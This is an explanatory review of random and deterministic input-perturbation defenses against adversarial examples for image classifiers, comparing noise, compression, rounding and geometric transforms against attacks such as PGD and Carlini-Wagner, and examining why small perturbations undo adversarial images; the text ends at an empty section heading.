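# Random and Deterministic Input Perturbations as Defenses Against Adversarial Examples

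## Perturbation defenses and the attacks they are meant to stop

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, although a person still sees the same thing. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery to 2013 and 2014 work by Biggio, Szegedy and their co-authors. It includes a photograph of a bagel that one network labels a piano after a change too small to notice.

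A perturbation defense changes an image before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of destroying the effect of the attacker's changes. The defender may add noise, compress the image, round its colours or shift it by a few pixels. Some of these perturbations are random, so the same image comes out differently each time, and others are deterministic. Most require little computation and leave the network unchanged, which explains much of their appeal. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of perturbation matters, whether randomness adds anything, and how much protection remains once the attacker knows about the defense.

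### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a list of small changes, δ, to the image x.

Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), and it can stay small even when every pixel changes a little. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An attack budget is a limit on one of these norms. A common budget, 8/255 in L∞, lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance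 perfectly measures what people perceive, so a budget is set by convention and does not mark the point at which a change becomes visible.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends a fixed budget. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Every value takes a small step α in that direction, and the attacker then pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With y for the correct label and Π for this pulling back, one step is

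x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇L(x(t), y) ).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss levelled off quickly and ended at similar values, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget.

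The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The attacker minimizes

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack searches for a small perturbation δ that makes a classifier assign the input x to a chosen class t. It minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g = max( (highest score of any class other than t) − (score of t), −κ ). The scores are the classifier's logits, c sets the weight of g relative to the size of the perturbation, and κ is the margin beyond which raising the score of t above the others no longer lowers g.

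Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and the scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. While another class scores higher than t, g is positive, and reducing it moves the image toward t. If the confidence setting κ is 0, g drops to 0 once t leads, and the attack then only has to reduce the size of the change. With a larger κ, the search continues until t leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest constant c at which the attack succeeds. They also write each colour value as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which keeps every candidate between 0 and 1.

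Setting κ = 0 produces adversarial examples that lie just across the boundary between two classes. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), these examples fool the network only weakly, and a slight further change may restore the correct label. Testing a perturbation defense only against such examples therefore covers only the easiest case.

### What the attacker knows

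A defended classifier's accuracy means little unless we also know what the attacker knew. Knowing the network is separate from knowing the defense. An attacker with white-box access has all the network's parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, but may not know that the defense alters images before they reach the network.

An unaware, or "non-adaptive", attacker does not know about the defense. They attack the bare network, and the defense then perturbs the finished adversarial examples. A partially informed attacker knows that some perturbation is applied to the input but has to guess which one. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) added this case in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, a benchmark of perturbation defenses from the University of Chicago, and believed that nobody had studied it before.

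An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against the entire defended system. Randomness and rounding make useful gradients hard to compute, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overcame both obstacles in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They averaged gradients over many random draws of the defense (expectation over transformation, EOT) and, when computing gradients, replaced steps that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations (backward-pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

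Query-based attackers see only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a score for every class from those who see only the predicted label. With scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time by raising and lowering the pixel by a small amount h and dividing the difference in score by 2h. With labels alone, an attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and move toward the original in random steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. Both methods are simplest when the classifier always returns the same output for the same image, but a random defense makes the output vary between queries.

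Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly after an attack within a stated budget. A perturbation defense affects both because it alters every image, attacked or not.

### The defense as a noisy channel

Dziedzic and Krishnan describe all these defenses with one scheme borrowed from signal processing. A channel C takes the image x and returns an altered copy x′, drawn from C(x), and the network f classifies x′ instead of x. If the channel is deterministic, only one x′ is possible. The defense succeeds against an adversarial image a, made from x, when f(C(a)) = f(x).

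The distortion of the channel is the average L2 distance between an image and its altered copy, E‖C(x) − x‖₂. The distortion of an attack that changes x to a is ‖a − x‖₂. Defenders hope that the channel can distort an image much more than the attack does without causing misclassification, because only the attack's change is chosen to mislead the classifier.

The same scheme covers noise added inside the network. If the network first computes internal values h(x) and then computes a label from them, a noise layer adds random numbers to h(x) before the second step. The defender can also add noise to the network's parameters.

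### The families of perturbation

The simplest random channel adds an independent random number to every colour value: x′ = x + ε. Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, uniform noise lies between −B and B, and Laplace noise has scale b, a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

Colour-depth reduction rounds each value v to b bits:

C(v) = round( (2ᵇ − 1) · v ) / (2ᵇ − 1).

With 4 bits, the permitted values are 0, 1/15, 2/15, ..., 1. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.40. If an attacker has moved it to 0.43, it still rounds to 0.40, which removes the change. If the attacker has moved it to 0.44, it rounds to 0.467, and the difference more than triples. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses this rounding together with median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it and works well for removing isolated extreme pixels.

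Other deterministic channels discard detail. A Fourier transform F writes the image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine texture. The defender multiplies the result by a mask M that is 1 up to a cutoff frequency and 0 above it, then transforms back: x′ = F⁻¹( F(x) · M ). Compression by singular value decomposition (SVD) treats the image as a matrix, splits it into weighted components and keeps only those with the largest weights. The Fourier waves are the same for every image, but SVD computes its components from each image separately. SVD can therefore preserve more quality at a given compression rate, but it takes more computation.

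JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients and rounds them, with the coarsest rounding for fine detail. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taskaya-Temizel (2018) found that JPEG2000, the successor to JPEG, defended better, especially at high compression. They attributed the benefit of both formats mainly to the suppression of high frequencies.

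Geometric defenses move or resize an image but keep its content. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) resize the image to a random size, then pad it with zeros at a random position. Padding 330 × 330 images to 331 × 331 pixels allowed only four positions, but the attack was still weaker when the attacker and defender used different ones. A one-pixel difference in scale also weakened it. Random cropping cuts out part of the image and enlarges it to the original size. According to Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, this works by displacing the attacker's changes, which depend on their position to succeed. The paper also introduced two defenses that reconstruct the image. Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, while image quilting rebuilds the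 image from patches of clean images.

Finally, a defender can draw several weak transformations at random from a pool and apply them together. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists the transformations in one such pool: reduced colour precision, JPEG noise, swirls, injected noise, Fourier perturbation, zooming, and groups of colour-space, contrast, grey-scale and denoising operations.

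### How large these changes are

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the root-mean-square change per value is s, the L2 length of the whole change is about s · √3072, or 55.4 · s. This ignores the clipping of values that would fall below 0 or above 1. For rounding to 4 bits, the permitted values are 1/15 apart and the errors spread roughly evenly over an interval of that width, so s is (1/15)/√12, about 0.019.

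| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | s per colour value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.03 | 0.030 | 1.66 |
| Uniform noise, B = 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.03 | 0.042 | 2.35 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.019 | 1.07 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |

The three kinds of noise share the parameter value 0.03 but differ in length by a factor of more than two. A fair comparison of defenses therefore has to match their distortion, not their parameter settings. Length also grows with image size. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), Gaussian noise of 0.03 has a length of about 11.6, so distances from the two collections are not comparable.

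Real attacks can be much smaller than any listed in the table. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Xu and colleagues measured average L2 lengths between 0.29 and 0.36 for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and 0.86 for FGSM. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 is about five times as long as a Carlini–Wagner perturbation, but it does not cancel the perturbation because its length is spread over thousands of directions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise typically moves the image by only 0.03, about a tenth of the attack's length. It can restore the correct label only when the adversarial image is close to the boundary of the correct class, as it is for examples made with κ = 0.

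Defenders can't freely increase the strength of a perturbation, because stronger perturbations lower accuracy even on images that haven't been attacked. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that on such images, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.56% to 92.59% under uniform noise of 0.03 and to 70.67% under noise of 0.1. Rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 91.9%, and rounding to 2 bits lowered it to 87.4%.

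### Where the idea came from

Researchers have studied input perturbations as a defense almost since the field began. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio reported that adversarial changes survive Gaussian noise fairly well and blurring less well. They also warned that an attacker can compute gradients through any preprocessing step and find new adversarial examples. A study of JPEG compression followed in 2016, and feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, and the transformation defenses of Guo's and Xie's groups followed in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that random resizing and padding, combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, took second place among the defenses in a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a squeezer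 alone as a defense. They observed that if the squeezer rounds pixels to one bit, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image then looks like a plain grey square, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) measured how well JPEG compression defends an ImageNet network against FGSM and ran an early test of why it works. The attack reduced accuracy from 58% to 23% at a budget of 1/255, and compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. Compression helped less against larger perturbations, raising accuracy from 11% to 26% at 5/255 and from 9% to 17% at 10/255. To test why compression works, they took the change that JPEG had made to each image attacked at 1/255, shuffled it at random and added it to the attacked image. The shuffled change had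 the same values as the original, and so the same size, but none of its structure. Accuracy dropped to 7%. They gave no figure for shuffled noise on clean images, so part of the drop may come from the noise itself. Still, the result is evidence against the view that only the size of a perturbation matters.

### Five claims to test

By the end of the decade researchers had proposed many such defenses and rarely compared them under the same conditions. *A Perturbation Analysis of Input Transformations for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a conference paper, named the observation they share: adversarial inputs are not robust themselves. Dziedzic and Krishnan set out to explain when and why that helps a defender, with experiments mainly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and arrived at five claims:

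1. All defenses that perturb the input, random or deterministic, work equally well.
2. Attacks carry over from one perturbation defense to another, so an attacker need only know that the defender uses some perturbation.
3. Noise layers throughout the network, with tuned strengths, give the best robustness in experiments.
4. Against adaptive attackers, perturbation defenses offer almost nothing unless the network has met the perturbations during training.
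5. Adversarial examples close to the original image are unusually sensitive to further perturbation, as the first and second derivatives of the network's output show.

The first claim is broader than its evidence. The comparison covers six channels (Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, colour-depth reduction, Fourier compression and SVD) but not resizing, padding or cropping. Distortion is a poor measure for those transformations, because shifting a sharply detailed image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance with almost no visible change. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the shuffled JPEG noise, although the attacks differed. FGSM uses its whole budget in one step and may overshoot the border between classes, whereas Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned their attacks to stay as close to the original image as possible.

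The third and fourth claims depend on how strong the attacks were. Carlini and Wagner point out that a successful attack sets an upper bound on a network's robustness, but only a proof sets a lower bound. A stronger attack may later break a defense that held in an experiment.

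## Benchmarks against attackers who do not know of the defense

The claim that all input perturbations work equally well rests on an experiment with an attacker who does not know of the defense. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked trained ResNet image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without any defense in place, using 40 iterations of PGD and 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then passed the adversarial images through a channel and had the same network classify the result. They did not retrain the networks, so any gain came from the channel alone.

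Without a defense, accuracy on the attacked images was 0%. With a well-chosen amount of perturbation, it rose to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on ImageNet. Noise, rounding and compression gave similar results. The CIFAR-10 network scores 93.56% on clean images, so restoring accuracy to 85% corrects roughly nine in ten of the errors the attack caused.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the channels caused similar amounts of distortion at the settings where each worked best. Gaussian noise and SVD compression change an input in very different ways, yet they reached about the same accuracy with changes of about the same size. If the shape or randomness of the noise mattered much, one channel should have reached a higher peak accuracy, or reached its peak with a much smaller change. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that the magnitude of a perturbation matters more than its type.

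Comparing each defense at its best setting keeps a poorly chosen parameter from making a channel look weak. The comparison measures how much each family could recover if the defender knew the attack and tuned the strength to it, but a real defender has to pick one setting before seeing the attack. Two channels with the same peak accuracy can still differ in how quickly accuracy falls as the setting moves away from the best one, and in how much accuracy they lose on clean images. All six channels also spread their change over most of the image, so the experiment does not test a channel that alters a few pixels strongly.

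### The recovery window

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a frog so that the network labels it a truck, and the defender adds noise of increasing strength. With very weak noise, the label stays "truck". At some strength, it returns to "frog". With still more noise, it changes again, to "bird" or some other class, because the noise now hides the frog. Dziedzic and Krishnan observed this sequence, from the adversarial class to the correct class and then to other classes. The recovery window is the range of noise strengths that restores the correct label.

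The lower end of the window depends on the attack, especially on how far it has pushed the image past the border of the correct class. The upper end depends mainly on the network, since a network that fails on noisy clean images will also fail on noisy adversarial ones.

A short calculation shows that the border cannot be flat. Let an adversarial image lie at distance m beyond a flat border, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Perpendicular to the border, the noise moves the image by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ. The image therefore returns to the correct side with probability

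P(recovery) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16% if m equals σ and 46% if m is a tenth of σ, and it never exceeds 50%. An average recovery of nine in ten is impossible under this model. The wrong class must instead occupy a thin or sharply curved region around the adversarial image, so that most directions lead out of it, which fits the curvature that Dziedzic and Krishnan measured there.

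Pixel deflection, a defense for ImageNet, replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another from a small window around it and repeats this many times. It uses a map of the regions that matter for classification to favor replacements in less important parts of the image. It then removes some of the resulting noise by splitting the image into wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales, and shrinking the small components.

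*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) reports accuracy after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pixel replacements, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy was 89.4%, 93.1%, 86.8% and 69.7%, respectively, on Carlini–Wagner images, and 75.7%, 79.7%, 71.7% and 69.1% on FGSM images. The gap between the two attacks is 13 points at 100 replacements but less than one point at 10,000, by which point accuracy on clean images has fallen from 98.1% to 80.3%. With that many replacements, the defense itself causes most of the errors, so the choice of attack makes little difference.

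### The cost on clean images

Rounding to 4 bits lowered the clean accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points, while uniform noise of 0.1 lowered it by more than twenty. Xu and colleagues measured almost the same drop for 4-bit rounding on a different CIFAR-10 network, from 94.84% to 93.11%. Median smoothing with a window of 2 × 2 pixels lowered that network's accuracy to 89.29%. The accuracy of their small ImageNet network was 69.70% without a defense, 68.00% with 4-bit rounding and 65.40% with the 2 × 2 median filter.

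These losses are much smaller than the gains of 80 points or more on attacked images, but they apply to all clean images. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, 4-bit rounding gains 84 points on images from the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and loses 1.7 points on clean ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 2% of incoming images are adversarial. The threshold for the median filter is about 6%. A system that is rarely attacked would lose accuracy on average, although its operator may still accept the loss if a successful attack would do great damage.

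### Voting over several noisy copies

Random channels let the defender classify several noisy copies of an image and take the most frequent label, which a single deterministic channel does not allow. Dziedzic and Krishnan did this with about 16 copies of each image and got higher accuracy than with a single copy.

Voting over noisy copies of an image helps when the noise usually restores the correct label and hurts when it doesn't. If each copy has a 0.7 probability of receiving the correct label and otherwise always receives the same wrong label, a majority of 15 independent copies is correct about 95% of the time. If that probability is only 0.4, the majority is correct about 21% of the time. If the border between classes were flat, voting would hurt on every adversarial image, because noise would restore the correct label less than half the time.

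*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* gives accuracy for a single run and for a majority vote over ten runs. Voting raised accuracy from 92.7% to 98.0% on Carlini–Wagner images, but only from 79.9% to 81.5% on FGSM images. Accuracy stayed at 83.7% for iterative FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step several times. Either the ten runs mostly agreed on those images, or gains and losses cancelled out. With larger perturbations, voting raised accuracy more, by 8.9 points for FGSM and 10 points for iterative FGSM. More of these images presumably lay near the edge of the window, where different draws give different labels.

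Voting requires more computation, since ten or sixteen copies take ten or sixteen passes through the network. It also makes random defenses harder to compare with deterministic ones. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, the paper on random resizing and padding, used 21 altered copies per image in the result that the pixel-deflection researchers compared with their own, while a study of rounding or JPEG normally uses one. Part of the apparent advantage of random defenses may come from averaging.

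### How a stronger attack closes the window

An attacker who does not know of these defenses can still defeat them by pushing an image further past the decision boundary than misclassification requires. The easiest way is to scale up the perturbation after the attack has finished. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues produced stronger Carlini–Wagner images by running the attack with κ = 0 and multiplying the resulting perturbation by a factor of at least 1.

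In the flat-border model, multiplying a perturbation of length 0.3 that just reaches the border by 1.5 puts the image 0.15 beyond it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 typically moves the image by 0.03 along the direction of the perturbation, a fifth of the distance back to the border. Real borders curve, so the numbers will differ, but the lower end of the window still rises as the attack goes deeper into the wrong class. The upper end stays the same because the network tolerates no more noise than before. Once the two ends meet, no strength of noise restores the label. A larger κ has a similar effect, as does a larger PGD budget, since PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed.

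Researchers noticed early that the best attacks were weaker against these defenses because their perturbations were so small. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the success of median smoothing partly to the attack being designed to change the input as little as possible.

The pixel-deflection experiments measured accuracy against attacks of different sizes, with the defense held at one setting. Attack size was measured as a normalized root-mean-square change. When FGSM grew from 0.05 to 0.12 on this scale, single-run accuracy under the defense fell from 79.9% to 61.5%. When iterative FGSM grew from 0.03 to 0.09, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Accuracy fell much less with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps toward it. When DeepFool grew from 0.02 to 0.08, accuracy fell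 from 86.3% to 82.4%.

JPEG compression also helped less as FGSM perturbations grew, and this decline is even clearer in the network's confidence than in its accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues found that at a perturbation size of 10/255, the average probability of the original label was 0.04 both before and after compression. They judged that even these largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye, so an attacker could still use them.

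A larger attack also defeats the use that Xu and colleagues actually recommended for their squeezers, which was to detect adversarial images. Their detector compares the network's class probabilities for an image, g(x), with those for its squeezed copy x′:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, and runs from 0 to 2. A high score marks the image as suspicious. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. The method depends on the recovery window, because if squeezing fails to change the adversarial label, the two sets of probabilities are close and the score stays low. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by increasing the strength of standard attacks.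 The resulting images showed very little visible distortion.

### How the early studies ranked the defenses

The original results for these defenses date from 2016 to 2018, and adaptive attackers later broke several of the defenses. Researchers chose their own networks, attack sizes and measures of success before *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) listed evaluation pitfalls to check for. The early studies are still useful for testing the equivalence claim because they cover attacks and channels that Dziedzic and Krishnan left out.

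Xu and colleagues tested each squeezer on 100 CIFAR-10 images per attack. They used the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and also an L0 version, which minimizes the number of pixels it alters. Ranges in the table cover two choices of target class. Non-local means, in the last row, replaces each patch of the image with an average of similar patches from a wider area.

| Squeezer | Clean images | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner L2 | Carlini–Wagner L0 |
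|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.55% | 17% | 40–47% | 0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.11% | 21% | 84% | 7–10% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 89.29% | 38% | 83–87% | 85–88% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 27% | 84–88% | 11% |

Against the L2 attack, the last three squeezers perform about equally well, which agrees with Dziedzic and Krishnan. The differences among them are within sampling error, since a result of 84% on 100 images has a standard error of almost 4 points. Against the L0 attack, the median filter recovers about 86% of the images, while 4-bit rounding recovers less than 10%.

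The L0 attack altered only about 2% of the pixels, but it changed some colour values by 0.65 or more on a 0-to-1 scale. Rounding to 4 bits moves a value by at most 1/30, so it leaves such a change almost intact. The median filter, however, replaces an isolated extreme pixel with a value from its neighbours.

On MNIST, the type of perturbation, not its strength, explains why the median filter outperformed rounding against the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The filter's greater loss of accuracy on clean images suggests that it is the stronger perturbation, but Xu and colleagues had already used the strongest rounding possible, which turns every pixel pure black or white. This rounding recovered every image from the L∞ version of the attack and none from the L0 version, while a 3 × 3 median filter recovered 59% to 67% of the L0 images.

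"Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection" compares more families of defenses on ImageNet by the share of successful adversarial images that each defense returns to the correct label. The attacks are only roughly matched in size, ranging from 0.02 to 0.06 on the paper's scale.

| Defense | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 5 bits | 6% | 2% | 31% | 96% |
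| Rounding to 2 bits | 13% | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 36% | 42% | 71% | 89% |
| Random resizing and padding | 48% | not given | 98% | 97% |
| Image quilting | 61% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Pixel deflection, full method | 77% | 93% | 95% | 98% |

Excluding 2-bit rounding, which is far too coarse for the Carlini–Wagner images, the defenses recover 84% to 98% of those images and 6% to 77% of the FGSM images. The equivalence result therefore holds for attacks that stop close to the border, where almost any moderate change is enough to recover the image, but not for attacks that overshoot.

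The two rows for rounding also show that the recovery window depends on the attack. Rounding to 5 bits undoes nearly all Carlini–Wagner changes but almost no iterative FGSM changes, while rounding to 2 bits works better against iterative FGSM than against Carlini–Wagner. A defender limited to these two settings would need to know the attack to choose the better one.

The ranking of compression methods also changes from one attack to another. In the pixel-deflection experiments, JPEG alone left 49.1% accuracy on FGSM images and wavelet denoising alone left 40.6%, but on Carlini–Wagner images wavelet denoising left 95.4% and JPEG 85.5%. Wavelet denoising was gentler, leaving 98.7% accuracy on clean images against 96.1% for JPEG, which may explain why it did better only on the attack that needs the least correction. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial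 Examples*, the lead of the wavelet-based JPEG2000 over JPEG also depended on how strongly the defender compressed the images. At least part of the apparent difference between families of methods therefore comes from the strength at which they were applied.

### Whether random defenses did better

Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Dziedzic and Krishnan. They ranked total variance minimization and image quilting above rounding, JPEG and other deterministic methods, and suggested that randomness was crucial.

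The attacks targeted an ImageNet network that classifies 76% of clean images correctly, and they increased in size while each defense stayed at one setting. Rounding used 3 bits and JPEG used quality 75. Quilting used a database of a million clean patches, each 5 × 5 pixels, and the cropping defense averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops. Cropping gave 40–60% accuracy, and total variance minimization and quilting gave 30–40%. Quilting lost hardly any accuracy as the attack grew, because the network receives an image made entirely of clean patches, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

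Cropping had an advantage in this comparison because the network had seen random crops during training but had never seen quilted images. When Guo and colleagues retrained a network for each transformation and tested it on the same adversarial images, every defense improved greatly. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of the attacks, even when the L2 norm of the attacker's change approached 8% of the image's. The retrained quilting network's accuracy was 70.07% on clean images and between 64% and 66% on images from the four attacks at 6% distortion.

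Part of that success came from the attacker targeting the wrong network. Guo and colleagues then gave the attacker the retrained networks but still concealed the transformation, and accuracy under quilting dropped to between 30.51% and 39.55%. Total variance minimization did best against the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 48.41%, and cropping did best against FGSM, with 49.52%. Rounding and JPEG were weak in this test. The ranking of the defenses therefore depended on the attack and on which network the attacker could see.

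These experiments are weaker evidence for randomness than the ranking suggests. In the tests on the original network and the first tests after retraining, Guo and colleagues always filled each position with the nearest patch in the database, so quilting was deterministic. It still held up well against strong attacks. They picked at random among the ten nearest patches only in later experiments. They also did not match the defenses by how much distortion each caused, so the gap between quilting and rounding could reflect the amount of distortion. Their theoretical argument concerns an attacker who must find one change that works for every random draw of the defense. An attacker who does not know of the defense never attempts this, so these benchmarks cannot test the argument.

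### Attacks that do not fit the pattern

Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the pattern of recovery does not hold for attacks that rotate the image, shift it, or reduce its contrast. In these attacks, the attacker looks for an angle, offset, or contrast level at which the network makes a mistake.

The recovery window depends on the attack being a finely tuned change that moderate noise can disrupt. Adding a little noise to a picture of a rotated frog doesn't undo the rotation, so a network that misclassifies the picture without noise will probably misclassify it with noise too. If the attacker reduces contrast instead, noise may even help the attack. Halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels that the network relies on, while the added noise stays the same size, so the noise is twice as large relative to the picture.

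## Measurements of why small perturbations undo adversarial examples

Moderate noise returns about nine in ten minimal adversarial examples to the correct class but changes the label of few clean images. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute this difference to instability. They argue that an attack moves an image to a point where a small further change can sharply alter the network's output, whereas the output changes slowly around natural images. They tested this by measuring the first and second derivatives of the output at both kinds of image.

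### The Taylor expansion

Let f(x) be the network's score for one class, and let e be the change that the defense makes to the image x. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new score:

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + eᵀ∇f(x) + ½ eᵀH(x)e.

The gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the score changes with each colour value. The Hessian H(x) is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Each of its eigenvalues measures how strongly the score curves along one direction, upward if the eigenvalue is positive and downward if it is negative.

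Dziedzic and Krishnan summarize the two terms with two numbers:

M1(x) = ‖∇f(x)‖₂ and M2(x) = λmax(H(x)),

the length of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A change of length ‖e‖ can raise the score by at most ‖e‖ · M1 through the first term and ½‖e‖² · M2 through the second. Larger values of M1 and M2 therefore leave more room for a defense to alter the prediction.

### Gradients and Hessians at adversarial images

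The gradient experiment used the images that the network classified correctly from a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0 produced one adversarial example from each. The experiment then measured ten gradients per image, one for each class. Each was the gradient of the loss, which is the penalty for the network's output if that class were the correct label, rather than the gradient of the class score used in the Taylor expansion. The original class had the smallest gradient on 99% of the original images, but the adversarial class had the smallest gradient on only 1% of the adversarial examples.

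Much of this contrast follows from the class probabilities alone, at least if the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers. Write z for the network's scores and p for the probabilities. The gradient of the loss for class c is then

∇L(c) = Σ p(k)∇z(k) − ∇z(c), summed over all classes k.

When the network assigns a probability close to 1 to class a, the sum is almost equal to ∇z(a), so ∇L(a) is almost zero. A confidently classified image therefore nearly always has its smallest gradient at the predicted class. If classes a and b are instead tied at one half each, ∇L(a) is ½(∇z(b) − ∇z(a)), and ∇L(b) is the same vector with the opposite sign. For a third class c, the gradient is ½(∇z(a) + ∇z(b)) − ∇z(c). If changes that raise the score of a tend to lower the score of b, ∇z(a) and ∇z(b) reinforce each other in the difference ∇z(b) − ∇z(a) and partly cancel in the sum ∇z(a) + ∇z(b),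 so the tied classes tend to have the largest gradients.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that, after an untargeted attack, the gradients for the original and adversarial classes were larger than those for other classes. An attack with κ = 0 stops when the two classes are nearly tied, so the 1% figure is about what the formula predicts. A natural photograph that the network scores equally as a frog and a bird should give a similar reading. The gradient result therefore mainly shows how close the two leading classes are.

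In another experiment, as the Gaussian noise added to adversarial CIFAR-10 images increased, the gradient for the adversarial class grew, the gradient for the original class shrank, and the label switched back early. With much more noise, the gradients converged to a single value.

The Hessian experiment used 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 network. The largest eigenvalue was on average about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals. This is better evidence for the instability account because it concerns the curvature of the output and not only the gap between two classes. However, the experiment tested only one convolutional network, and the outputs of newer architectures such as vision transformers may curve differently.

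### Worst-case bounds and random noise

M1 and M2 bound the effect of the worst possible change of a given length. The random noise a defender adds is not aimed in the worst direction, so its typical effect is much smaller. The worst and typical effects compare as follows for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Term | Largest rise at the noise's typical length | Actual effect of Gaussian noise |
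|---|---|---|
| First order | 55.4 · σ · M1 | mean 0, standard deviation σ · M1 |
| Second order | 1,536 · σ² · M2 | mean ½ · σ² · (sum of all eigenvalues) |

The first-order bound overstates the typical effect by a factor of about 55. More importantly, the first-order effect of noise is as likely to move the score away from the correct class as toward it. A steep gradient only makes these fluctuations larger.

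Only the second-order term shifts the score on average, and this shift depends on the sum of all 3,072 eigenvalues. A tenfold increase in the largest eigenvalue doesn't imply a large sum, because many of the others may be negative. If f is the score of the adversarial class, the largest eigenvalue also limits only how far that score can rise, whereas recovery requires it to fall. The Hessian measurement therefore shows that adversarial images lie in more strongly curved regions, but not that the curvature favours the correct class.

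### What frequent recovery implies about the boundary

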